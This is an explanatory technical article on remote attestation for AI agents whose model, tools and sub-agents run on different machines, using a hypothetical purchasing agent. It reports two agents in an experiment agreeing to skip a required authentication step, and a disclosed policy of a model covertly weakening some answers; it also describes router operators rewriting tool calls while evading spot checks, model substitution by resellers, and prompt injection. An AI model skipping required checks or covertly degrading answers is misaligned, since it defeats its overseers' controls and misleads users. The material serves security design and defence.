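# Attesting composite AI agents whose model, tools and sub-agents run in different places

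## What remote attestation proves, and how an agent comes to run in many places

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which software it is running inside protected hardware. It is part of confidential computing, a family of techniques that protect data while a processor is working on them. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the software cannot reach, and the distant party checks the signature. Attestation is usually used with rented computers. For example, a hospital that processes patient records on a cloud provider's machine can check which software the machine is running before sending any records, instead of having to trust the provider.

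An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and calls other software to carry out a task of several steps. Agents now handle contracts, passwords and payments, so the people who depend on them have the same problem as the hospital. They also have a harder problem, because an agent's model, tools and data often sit on different computers that belong to different companies, while one attestation describes one protected environment. The hardware is already in use. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 International Data Corporation poll of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations ran confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

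### Enclaves

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is an area that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. It may hold part of one program, as in Intel's older SGX technology, or a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. A program called the hypervisor runs many virtual machines on one physical server and can ordinarily read everything inside them.

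Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP prevent the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's memory. The processor encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key, so the hypervisor can start and stop the machine but sees only ciphertext. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) treats the cloud provider as a party the customer trusts only for availability. Intel's trust model for TDX is similar. The customer has to trust the processor and a few pieces of Intel code, but need not trust the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the BIOS or the platform's administrator.

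Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100, which works only with a confidential virtual machine. The GPU blocks the host from directly accessing most of its memory (90% in the paper's example), and the virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through a shared buffer, encrypted under keys they have negotiated. Inside the GPU package, the data are unencrypted but protected by access controls, because NVIDIA's design assumes that no attacker will open the package and probe it.

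Isolation alone does little for a remote customer, since the hypervisor that cannot read the virtual machine is also the program that launches it, and a dishonest provider could launch an altered copy. The processor therefore produces a measurement, a cryptographic hash of what it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the data changes. On SEV-SNP the hypervisor submits the initial memory page by page to AMD's security processor, a separate processor that runs AMD's own firmware. For each page it updates a running digest, LD, which Powell gives in slightly simplified form as

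LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

where ‖ means joining the data end to end and the metadata describe the page. Each digest feeds into the next, so the final value depends on every page and on their order. TDX has a counterpart, the MRTD, and Intel (2024) adds registers called RTMRs, to which the system can append measurements while the machine runs.

A hash proves nothing unless it is signed, because anyone can copy a number. Every AMD chip holds a unique secret, which it combines with the version numbers of its firmware and microcode to derive the key that signs attestation reports. The signature therefore ties a report to one chip at one reported patch level. To smooth an update, the host may have the chip report an older version than the one it runs, but never a newer one. AMD publishes a signed certificate for each such key stating that it belongs to a genuine AMD chip, and a second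 certificate links that one to AMD's root key. On TDX, a small protected Intel program on the same host, called the Quoting Enclave, checks that the report originated on that host and then signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. NVIDIA's chain has five certificates. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifying software replaces the root certificate supplied by the GPU's driver with its own copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise present a chain of its own making.

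### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a company rents a SEV-SNP virtual machine to work on a database. The company wants to give the machine the database password only when it knows the machine is running the company's own software.

1. The company's checking service sends the machine a nonce, a random number that the service has never used before.
2. A program inside the machine generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and places the result in a 64-byte field that the attestation report reserves for the guest. AMD's firmware copies this field without interpreting it.
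3. The security processor fills in the rest of the report (launch measurement, firmware versions, chip identifier, and the machine's policy on such things as debugging) and signs it. The report travels back through the hypervisor under encryption and integrity protection, so the hypervisor can block it but cannot alter it unnoticed.
4. The service follows the certificates to AMD's root key and checks the signature. It recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key, rejects firmware older than its minimum, and compares the launch measurement with the value it expects.
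5. If every check passes, the service encrypts the password with the public key from step 2 and sends it. Only the machine holds the private key, provided that its code has kept that key to itself.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out an agreed vocabulary for remote attestation. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the internet's technical standards. The machine is the attester, and its signed report is evidence. The checking service is the verifier, which compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software, and issues a verdict, the attestation result. Whoever acts on the verdict is the relying party, in this case the company, which holds the password. The verifier also relies on an endorser, which vouches for the hardware,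 as AMD does with its certificates, and a reference value provider, which supplies the expected measurements. In the database example the company built the software image, so it is its own reference value provider.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe two ways for a verifier's result to reach the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back. In the passport model, the attester gets the result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that needs it.

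One organisation can hold several roles, and for GPUs it often does. NVIDIA certifies the device, publishes the "golden" measurements and offers a remote verification service, so a customer who uses all three relies on one company throughout. A server with a confidential GPU also produces more than one piece of evidence. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, describes machines in which one environment attests what booted on the main processor and another attests what booted on the GPU. In the arrangement that Intel documents for its own attestation service, Intel verifies the processor evidence and NVIDIA verifies the GPU evidence. Combining such pieces of evidence into a statement about the whole system is a separate problem.

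The nonce provides freshness, the assurance that evidence is current and not a replay of an old report. If the verifier sends a nonce at noon and receives a valid report containing it two seconds later, the signature is at most two seconds old. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives: signed timestamps, which need a trustworthy clock that many enclaves lack, and epoch identifiers, which a distributor sends to all parties at intervals. With any of these methods, a recent signature may cover old facts. A machine that started in March still signs its March measurement in October. Its state may also change a moment after it signs, and a verifier can only keep the time between the signature and its own reliance on the report short.

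### What a valid verdict means

A positive result supports only the claim that, at launch, a genuine chip at a given patch level loaded exactly the code with a given hash. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX machines, the verifier decides which checks to make, and a verifier that skips the patch level check can't confirm that part of the claim.

Attestation does not show that code is safe. A program with a back door passes if its hash is among the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues separate trust, which is a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. Attestation provides information about trustworthiness, but the party must still choose whether to trust the system. The same limit applies to the hardware vendor's own firmware. Gu and colleagues observe that a valid signature from NVIDIA shows that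 firmware is authentic, but authentic firmware can have vulnerabilities. Attestation exposes the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse one with a known flaw, but it cannot expose a flaw that nobody has found. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended", but a comparison of hashes can establish only the first two.

How much a matching hash proves depends on where the reference value comes from. If a service's operator writes the code, publishes the expected hash and lets nobody read the source code, a match shows only that the operator runs what it said it would run. A customer who has inspected the source code, and can rebuild the program and obtain the same hash, also learns from a match that the service runs the code they inspected.

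A valid report also doesn't prove whose machine produced it, since anybody can rent a genuine AMD server and load a published image on it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that might want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. To tell them apart, the verifier needs more information, such as a list of particular devices or keys. Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, because an attacker who obtains one, in the factory or afterwards, can forge evidence that passes every check.

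### The parts of an agent

Forough and colleagues define an agentic system as one built on a language model that works through a multi-step task with little or no human intervention. They divide its work into perception, planning, memory, action and coordination with other agents. The agent's own code, called the orchestrator, is ordinary software that connects these functions. A language model only turns text into text. The orchestrator assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool, the orchestrator runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Unless the orchestrator trims it, the prompt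 for each call includes everything produced in the previous rounds.

Tools may search the web, query a database or make a payment. Some agents also retrieve passages from a document store and add them to the prompt, and some delegate part of the task to a sub-agent, which runs its own loop. Two protocols connect most of these parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common message format that lets an application built on a language model connect to servers that offer it tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another, possibly in a different company, and delegate a task to it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

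A composite agent is one whose parts run in different places. The parts are separated mostly for commercial reasons. Developers of closed models keep the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and sell access through an API, an interface that other programs call over the network. Models with public weights can run anywhere, but the large ones need GPUs that many firms would rather rent than own. A search tool is usually a vendor's product. Records stay with whoever is responsible for them, and a supplier's sales agent runs at the supplier. Forough and colleagues caution that a protected boundary around one component does not extend to the rest, so tool interfaces and channels between agents may lie outside it even when the model runs in an enclave.

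### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a pump manufacturer uses an agent to buy components, and an employee asks it for 400 bearings by the end of the month. The orchestrator sends the request to an open-weight model. Following the model's output, it fetches the current supply agreements from a contract store and then market prices from a search tool. It uses a more capable closed model, through that model's API, for the harder task of comparing offers. It then chooses a supplier, delegates the negotiation of delivery dates to the supplier's own agent, and places the order when it receives the terms. The supply agreements contain confidential discounts that competitors would like to see.

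| Part | Who operates it | Can it attest itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The manufacturer, in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine that it rents from a cloud provider | Yes |
| Open-weight model server | A hosting company, on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | Yes, with separate evidence for the virtual machine and the GPU |
| Closed model API | The company that developed the model | No; the developer offers its customers no evidence |
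| Contract store | A document-hosting firm, in an Intel TDX virtual machine | Yes |
| Price-search tool | A price-comparison company, on ordinary servers | No; it has no enclave |
| Supplier's sub-agent | Whichever supplier the agent picks for this order | Unknown until the agent picks one |

A component's role under RFC 9334 can change from one call to the next. When the orchestrator requests a supply agreement, the contract store is the relying party, and it releases the document only after a verifier has approved the orchestrator's evidence. When the orchestrator passes the agreement's terms to the open-weight model, the orchestrator is the relying party and needs evidence from the model server. The manufacturer's finance director wants to know whether the discounts stayed confidential through the whole purchase, so she is a relying party for all six parts at once, but she can count on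 evidence from only three of them.

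## What one enclave's measurement says about the whole agent

The finance director can most easily get evidence about the orchestrator. The manufacturer wrote that program, so it has the source code and the expected hash, and she can request a signed report from the rented virtual machine at any time. To judge what she can conclude from the report, she has to distinguish three sets. The *measured set* contains everything whose hash goes into the evidence. The *trusted set* contains everything that must work correctly, and everyone who must act honestly, for a given conclusion to be true. The *influence set* contains everything that can change the agent's output.

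### The three sets for the purchasing agent

Whoever builds an enclave image decides much of what the measurement covers. If the manufacturer builds the orchestrator's standing prompt, its tool rules and the address of the closed model's API into the image, the launch hash covers them all. If the orchestrator reads them from a configuration file after launch, the hash covers only the code that reads the file, unless that code also checks the file against a hash stored in the image. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, speculate that the measurement could also include an agent's tools, provided the tools don't change during a session. This would work fully only for tools that run inside the enclave. The image can hold the price-search tool's address and description, but the tool's code stays on the price-comparison company's servers.

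*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, measures a different set of components. Just before a run, a monitor compares the model, the pinned tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses to start the agent if any differ. This would catch a prompt swapped in after launch. But the monitor does not check the binaries, the container or the host, and it signs nothing that a remote party could check. It also does not recheck agents that the request reaches later in other organisations, and so far it exists only in a simulation.

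What the finance director must trust depends on what she wants to conclude. To conclude that the approved orchestrator launched on a genuine chip, she must trust AMD's processor and firmware, the people who maintain the reference values, and the verifier's code, which *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts as part of the trusted base. The reference values must also be current, because an old list may still approve a version that the company has withdrawn. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) attaches this condition to any passed check. To conclude that the discounts stayed confidential, she must also trust everyone who receives them.

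The influence set is the largest, because a model's next step depends on all the text in its prompt. The employee's wording, a clause in a supply agreement or a product description on a web page can each change the order. A malicious page can also contain instructions that the model follows, an attack called prompt injection.

| Part | In the orchestrator's measured set? | In the trusted set for "the discounts stayed confidential"? | In the influence set for the order? |
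|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's code, with built-in prompt and tool rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD's processor and firmware | No; the report lists firmware versions separately | Yes | Only if faulty |
| Verifier and reference values | No | Yes | Only by withholding approval |
| Cloud provider's hypervisor | No | No | Only by delaying or blocking traffic |
| Open-weight model server | No; it has its own evidence | Yes | Yes |
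| Contract store | No; it has its own evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model API | No | Yes, if a prompt contains discounts | Yes |
| Price-search tool | No | Only if a query reveals a discount | Yes |
| Supplier's sub-agent | No | Only if it learns another supplier's terms | Yes |

### From a valid report to a named model

All five remote parts can change the order, and none is in the orchestrator's measured set. A tempting argument passes over this:

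1. The orchestrator's report is valid, so a genuine chip launched an image with the expected hash.
2. The manufacturer built that image from source code it has read, so this is the code that launched.
3. The code sends the offers to a closed model, which it names, and the search to a price tool at a fixed address.
4. Therefore that model and that tool produced the comparison and the prices.

Steps 1 to 3 can all be true while step 4 is false. The orchestrator's code identifies the model only by an address and a model name. It opens an encrypted connection, checks a certificate showing that the server belongs to the right domain, sends the model name with the prompt, and receives text. The server's operator decides what to do with the model name, so measuring the code establishes which address it calls but not which model answers. Step 4 also requires that the operator's servers run what the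 operator says they run, and the orchestrator's hash contains no information about those servers. Forough and colleagues list execution integrity and provenance as separate security goals. Execution integrity means that the attested code and its state are the ones the relying party intended, while provenance concerns where a message or tool output came from and which attested components influenced it. The first three steps support execution integrity for the orchestrator, and step 4 is a claim about provenance.

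Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put the missing premise in mathematical form. The model that the customer pays for gives each possible output y a probability P_spec(y | x) when the prompt is x. The server's answers follow some distribution P_actual(y | x), and the provider is honest if

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

for every prompt the customer might send. A customer who sees only text has to estimate the left-hand side from samples. Providers have a reason to make the two sides differ, since a smaller model, or the same model with its weights stored at lower precision, costs less to run. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. A provider can also substitute on only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as the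 hard case for an auditor and the economically relevant one.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of model substitution by "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models. They searched for research code that used a reseller's address but kept the official model name, and found 17 such services used in 187 papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which compares the answers to crafted prompts with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Fingerprints are probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for substitution, not proof of it. Still, an attested orchestrator could have called any of these endpoints and produced a valid attestation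 report.

The purchasing agent calls the developer's own API, where a secret model swap for profit is less likely. Even there, the model name in the code does not guarantee what answers a request, as three cases from one developer show. In the first, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, which degraded the answers. The bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and a user's follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server.

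The second is an option documented in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A program can request Claude Fable 5 and let another Claude model answer whenever a safety classifier declines the request. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model. The response names the model that answered, so the orchestrator can record it, but it must trust the provider to report the name correctly.

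The third was a policy that Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Fable 5, released in June 2026. The model would give weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the card's list of methods, which included modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, and its estimate that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company decided to make the safeguards visible after researchers protested. In all three cases a customer's orchestrator would have kept the same hash.

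### The conditional claim

Let f be the orchestrator's code, x the employee's request and y₁, …, yₙ the replies from the remote parts. Suppose the orchestrator hashes x together with its output r and puts the result in the field that the attestation report reserves for the guest. The report then supports

r = f(x; y₁, …, yₙ)

for whatever replies came back from the addresses in the code. To say anything about the whole agent, the finance director has to assume that each reply is what the declared model or tool would return. The claim that survives is conditional: if the remote parts behave as declared, this logic produced this output. It also matters where the declaration is. Anthropic had disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguards in one paragraph of a 319-page document, so in a sense the model was behaving as declared when it gave those weakened answers.

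Some conclusions hold whatever the replies are. If the code rejects every order above 20,000 euros, no model or supplier can cause a larger one. The limit has to be in the code, because an instruction in a prompt gives no such assurance. In an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, two agents in one run agreed to skip an authentication step that their policy required. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite this experiment and conclude that deterministic code outside the model must enforce such rules.

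The conditional claim is most useful when the threat comes from whoever operates the machine. Xie and colleagues study LLM routers, intermediaries that forward an agent's requests to model providers and can read everything they forward. A dishonest router operator can rewrite a tool call so that the agent runs a different command, or replace a software package with a malicious one of similar name. The operator can also hold back such changes until a chosen keyword appears, which defeats spot checks, or copy passwords and keys out of the traffic. Xie and colleagues propose an attested relay, whose guarantee is also conditional because it assumes that the provider and the model are honest. The manufacturer's cloud provider could do similar damage to an unprotected orchestrator. If the orchestrator runs in an enclave, the cloud provider's administrators cannot rewrite the prompt, take the key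 for the closed model's API or remove the spending limit, and the finance director can check that the enclave is in place.

The same claim is nearly empty if the orchestrator is thin. A hundred-line orchestrator might only forward the employee's request to the closed model and place whatever order came back. Its report would be just as valid, but the remote model would make every decision, so the claim would amount to "if the remote model chose well, the order is good". Xie and colleagues' relay is also thin, but its users only want to know whether their messages arrived unread and unaltered, and the relay's own code determines that.

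The claim is also less useful to people who cannot read f. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, suggests having a language model audit the private code for them inside an enclave and tying the audit to the code's hash. In a small test of AI auditors, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of their relay's security rules. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten. But the relay's trusted path is only 851 lines long, and a developer hiding a back door would probably take more care than someone planting test cases.

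### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making a conditional claim about a working agent. In its scenario, a user talks to a stranger's agent online. The developer claims to run a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe inputs, outputs or tool calls, but the user cannot check this, and the developer does not want to publish the agent's prompts.

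1. The developer places an open-source guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program and launches the wrapper in an enclave, which measures it.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which stays outside the measurement.
3. A proxy inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, and it applies the guardrail to everything that passes through.
4. For an input x and a response r, the enclave obtains a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and Hash(x, r).
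5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the public wrapper, and recomputes the hash of x and r.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model, and ran the agent as a Telegram bot. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's own hypervisor makes the measurement. Their design therefore requires trusting Amazon, whereas the purchasing agent's design does not require trusting the cloud provider.

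Guardrail checks and response generation took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. On one set of test prompts, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds, although times varied widely between runs. Producing the signed document took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The enclave needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. Jin and colleagues also altered the guardrail's code, the signed document and the response in turn, and verification failed every time, as expected with hashes and signatures. These tests show that the implementation works, but they do not test the guardrail's judgement.

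Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the proof leaves some risks open. Guardrails make mistakes, and Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier in the experiments, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can study it and find harmful answers that pass. A flaw in the wrapper might let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail, so they advise limiting the private part to prompts that cannot execute. They leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the external APIs, and they warn developers against advertising the system as proof of safety.

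The problem with external APIs also applies to the guardrail, because in the experiments Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial routing service. The evidence shows that measured code sent the text to OpenRouter, requested Llama Guard 3 by name, and acted on the verdict that came back, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the verdict. Proving that the guardrail itself ran would require its weights to be inside the enclave, or separate evidence from the server that runs them.

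The Telegram version has a second gap, since it hashes the response but not the input. In the paper's example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the attested answer begins "No." Someone could present a short answer like that under a different question, and it would still pass every check.

### Moving everything into one enclave

To avoid the trouble with remote parts, the manufacturer might try to put the model, the tools and the documents into one measured image, which is feasible for some of them. It could run the open-weight model beside the orchestrator, on a confidential GPU of its own, and add any tool that needs no outside data, such as a calculator. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a design by Bodea and colleagues that already runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine and extends the protection to the GPU.

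The manufacturer cannot run the closed model in its own enclave because it does not have the weights. The model's developer could run it in an enclave and offer evidence, but that would be a second enclave under a different operator. Cai and colleagues see such hardware as a path to provable model integrity, but providers would have to adopt it. Alternatively, the manufacturer could give up the closed model and let the open-weight one compare offers, which would lower the quality of the comparison.

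Third-party data causes a different difficulty because it changes. The manufacturer could copy its supply agreements into the image, but each amendment would then either change the hash, and with it the reference value, or enter after launch as unmeasured data. The supplier's sub-agent is harder to include because it negotiates for the other side. The supplier would have to hand over a program that may hold its lowest acceptable price, and the program would still need current stock levels from the supplier's own systems.

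Live web tools are the hardest to consolidate, because they are useful for data that did not exist when the manufacturer built the image. The enclave can contain the code that fetches a price page, but nobody can publish a reference value for tomorrow's prices. Even in the most consolidated design that Forough and colleagues sketch, which puts the model, memory, credentials and tool checks inside one boundary, external storage, retrieval services and APIs remain outside or only partly covered.

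Putting more components in one enclave also increases the amount of code that must be trusted. Xie and colleagues keep their enclave small because a guarantee is only as strong as the code it depends on. If the manufacturer moved its web-page parser into the orchestrator's enclave, a flaw in the parser could expose the payment credentials held there.

Even when the model runs inside the enclave, its hash does not show how the agent will behave. Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish attestation of the substrate (the code and the machine) from attestation of behaviour. For a deterministic service whose code and path are fixed at launch, attesting the substrate also attests the behaviour, but an agent's path depends on its model's reasoning over inputs that nobody knows in advance. Attempts to attest more than a code hash predate these agents. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces them through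 Haldar and colleagues' "semantic" attestation of higher-level properties and PRIMA, which covered information flows relevant to a security policy. The paper's own system attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. Such evidence could help the finance director audit a purchase or stop one midway, but it would not exist yet when the contract store has to decide whether to release the first agreement.

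## Layered and composite attestation

Since the manufacturer cannot move every part of the purchasing agent into one enclave, it might leave the parts where they are and combine their evidence. Engineers already do this inside single machines, whose processors, firmware and graphics cards come from different makers and have separate measurements. RFC 9334 describes layered attestation, in which each stage of a machine's start-up measures the next, and composite attestation, in which a lead attester gathers the evidence that several attesters produce and passes it to the verifier.

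### A boot sequence and a router

Birkholz and colleagues explain layering with a device that has a BIOS in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The BIOS hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. The final evidence contains one set of claims about the bootloader, signed by the BIOS, and another about the kernel, signed by the bootloader. The kernel could also measure an application and add a third set. No earlier stage measures the BIOS, so its manufacturer usually vouches for it with an endorsement.

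A verifier has to check layered evidence from the bottom up. A tampered bootloader could report any hash for the kernel, so the verifier can trust the claim about the kernel only if the claim about the bootloader passes. The bootloader must also be unable to change the claims about itself, so the BIOS either signs them or keeps them in tamper-proof storage.

The orchestrator can use layering to attest its own configuration file, but the layers do not extend beyond its virtual machine. It cannot hash the closed model because it does not start the model and cannot read the model's memory.

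Birkholz and colleagues illustrate composite attestation with a large network router that has a chassis and several slots. Each slot has its own attesting environment and produces its own evidence, but only the main slot, the lead attester, can communicate with the verifier. It collects the other slots' evidence, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. One slot's evidence does not depend on another's, whereas a kernel's evidence depends on the bootloader's. The verifier relies on the lead attester to find out which slots exist and how they fit together.

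Birkholz and colleagues define a composite device as an entity whose trustworthiness depends on appraising all of its sub-entities. The sub-entities can be in separate boxes, as in their example of a group of routers joined by network links, with one router as the lead. The purchasing agent fits this definition, but it may lack the features that make the router's combined evidence informative.

### One virtual machine with one GPU

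The purchasing agent's open-weight model server is a small composite device, with separate evidence for its TDX virtual machine and its GPU. If the manufacturer wants to send this server a secret key, the exchange can follow the one for the database password, with GPU evidence added. Software in the virtual machine puts the verifier's nonce into the machine's TDX evidence and into its request for the GPU's signed measurements. The verifier receives both pieces of evidence, may pass each to its vendor's checking service, and issues one result containing a verdict on each part and the virtual machine's public key. The manufacturer encrypts the secret key with that public key.

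Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (2026) propose a format for this combined result in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. Their draft covers machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and builds on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed attestation claims. The result has separate entries for the TDX machine, the GPU and the guest operating system's start-up, and each entry keeps the attester's claims apart from the verifier's conclusions. Under the draft's currently preferred rule, the overall status is the lowest status of any part.

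Even if every part passes attestation, the parts may not be working together, since the virtual machine and the GPU could be in different data centres. The format therefore has an optional field that records whether the verifier could prove that all the parts are bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". A shared nonce shows that both signatures are recent, but it does not justify "true", because a dishonest host could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another server and return that GPU's answer.

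The encrypted link between the virtual machine and the GPU closes this gap. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, opens the session through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets devices prove their identity and agree on keys. A GPU elsewhere that only answered the nonce would not have the session keys, so it could not read the data. If the virtual machine's measurements cover the driver, a verifier can conclude that the measured code is running, that it sends data only to a GPU that has proved its identity, and that this GPU's firmware has an approved measurement. The IETF draft *EAT DA* (2026), on assigning devices to confidential virtual machines, likewise requires a device to give the virtual machine evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration before the machine trusts it.

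The reasoning also depends on the machine staying unchanged, because the result describes it only at the moment of evidence collection. Kostal and colleagues therefore assume that nobody adds a GPU after deployment, and they require the platform to block such changes. They also assume that the GPUs in one machine do not pass confidential data directly to each other. A GPU can produce evidence for other purposes, such as a data centre's maintenance checks, so the format records the purpose and a relying party can reject evidence made for a different one.

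Under these conditions, composition works well for the narrow question of whether a manufacturer's secret will stay inside a closed group of components. Each component is either in the group with its own evidence or cut off from the data. In the approach Kostal and colleagues call "all-or-nothing", the relying party releases the secret only if every component passes and all are bound together. Their draft does not cover cases where a relying party trusts only some components, or trusts them with only some data.

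### Checking the parts and checking the arrangement

A server may contain many devices beyond a single GPU, and each may produce evidence differently. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz et al., 2026) classifies composite attesters by what the lead attester does with the other parts' evidence.

| Class | What the lead attester does | Who judges the components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the components' code directly and signs all the claims itself | The remote verifier |
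| 1 | Relays each component's own signed evidence without judging it | The remote verifier |
| 2 | Judges the components with its own verifier and reports the verdicts | The lead attester's verifier |
| 3B | Forwards the components' evidence with its own | Component verifiers, which the remote verifier consults |
| 3P | Obtains verdicts from outside verifiers and includes them in its evidence | The outside verifiers |
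| 4 | Has two attesting environments that measure the same target, one passing evidence to the other | The remote verifier |
| 5 | Combines several of these methods | Depends on the component |

Class 0 worked on older computers because the main processor could read an expansion card's memory directly. Modern connections such as PCIe resemble networks, and the processor reaches the card's memory through the card's own firmware. If that firmware is compromised, it could return the contents the processor expects, so the card has to sign its own evidence. This problem is worse for a service that the orchestrator reaches over the internet.

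In classes 2, 3B and 3P, one verifier's verdict becomes part of the evidence that another verifier examines. Richardson and colleagues call this stacked attestation and distinguish it from layering, which produces a single set of evidence about successive stages. Stacking makes freshness harder to establish because several verifiers may each issue a nonce. Richardson and colleagues suggest either that all the verifiers use one nonce, signed by the verifier that started the process, or that each uses its own and the attester proves separately that the verdicts are recent.

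Richardson and colleagues also give separate names to the verifier that examines components ("le petit") and the one that examines how the components fit together ("le grand"). Their example is a car whose wheels each attest themselves. A car with only three sound wheels is not trustworthy, but a fifth wheel may be acceptable if it is in the holder for the spare. Checking each wheel on its own cannot show whether one is missing or whether an extra one is in the holder. Their March draft did not settle how the lead attester binds the collection together, and its security section was a placeholder. In August 2026 they moved the work to the wiki of the IETF's attestation group and left the draft as a pointer to it.

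Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, propose a concrete format for the binding. The lead attester is typically the server's root of trust, a protected component on which the rest of the platform's security depends. It signs one token containing the verifier's nonce, its own identity and measurements, and a hash of each device's evidence. The evidence travels beside the token in the form the device signed, hence the name "detached". For every label E, such as "env.gpu.0", the verifier requires

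digest[E] = SHA-384(evidence[E])

and it rejects the bundle if the labels in the token differ from those beside it. It must also check each device's own signature and confirm that each piece of evidence contains the same nonce. Without that last check, somebody could attach last month's GPU evidence to today's token. Because the token holds only hashes, its size grows with the number of devices and not with the length of their evidence.

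Sun and colleagues treat the software that collects the evidence as untrusted. It cannot forge a device's signature or the lead attester's, but it controls which hashes and labels the lead attester signs. For example, if a server should have two network cards, the collector could leave out the one with outdated firmware. Every signature would still be valid and every hash would still match. The verifier can notice the missing card only if it has a separate, trusted list of what the server should contain, which Sun and colleagues call a platform composition endorsement. To detect swapped labels, the verifier also needs this list to show which device identity belongs under each label.

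Even with that list, the format does not prove where a device is physically connected or stop somebody from relaying evidence from a device elsewhere. Sun and colleagues leave that to an additional hardware or transport binding, such as the session between the driver and the GPU. They also put attestation by a cloud customer out of scope, so the format would help a data centre check its servers more directly than it would help the manufacturer. The draft is at an early stage. Its first version is dated 1 September 2026, its authors from Microsoft and NVIDIA submitted it as individuals, and its worked example uses made-up bytes in place of a real network card's evidence.

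### Several verifiers for one machine

One verifier may be unable to judge every component. Deshpande and colleagues give several reasons, including that a data centre adds new kinds of device faster than one verifier can learn to check them, and that a firm may not want to reveal its reference values or its rules for judging evidence to somebody else's verifier. Their draft, which the IETF's attestation group has adopted, describes how verifiers could share the work.

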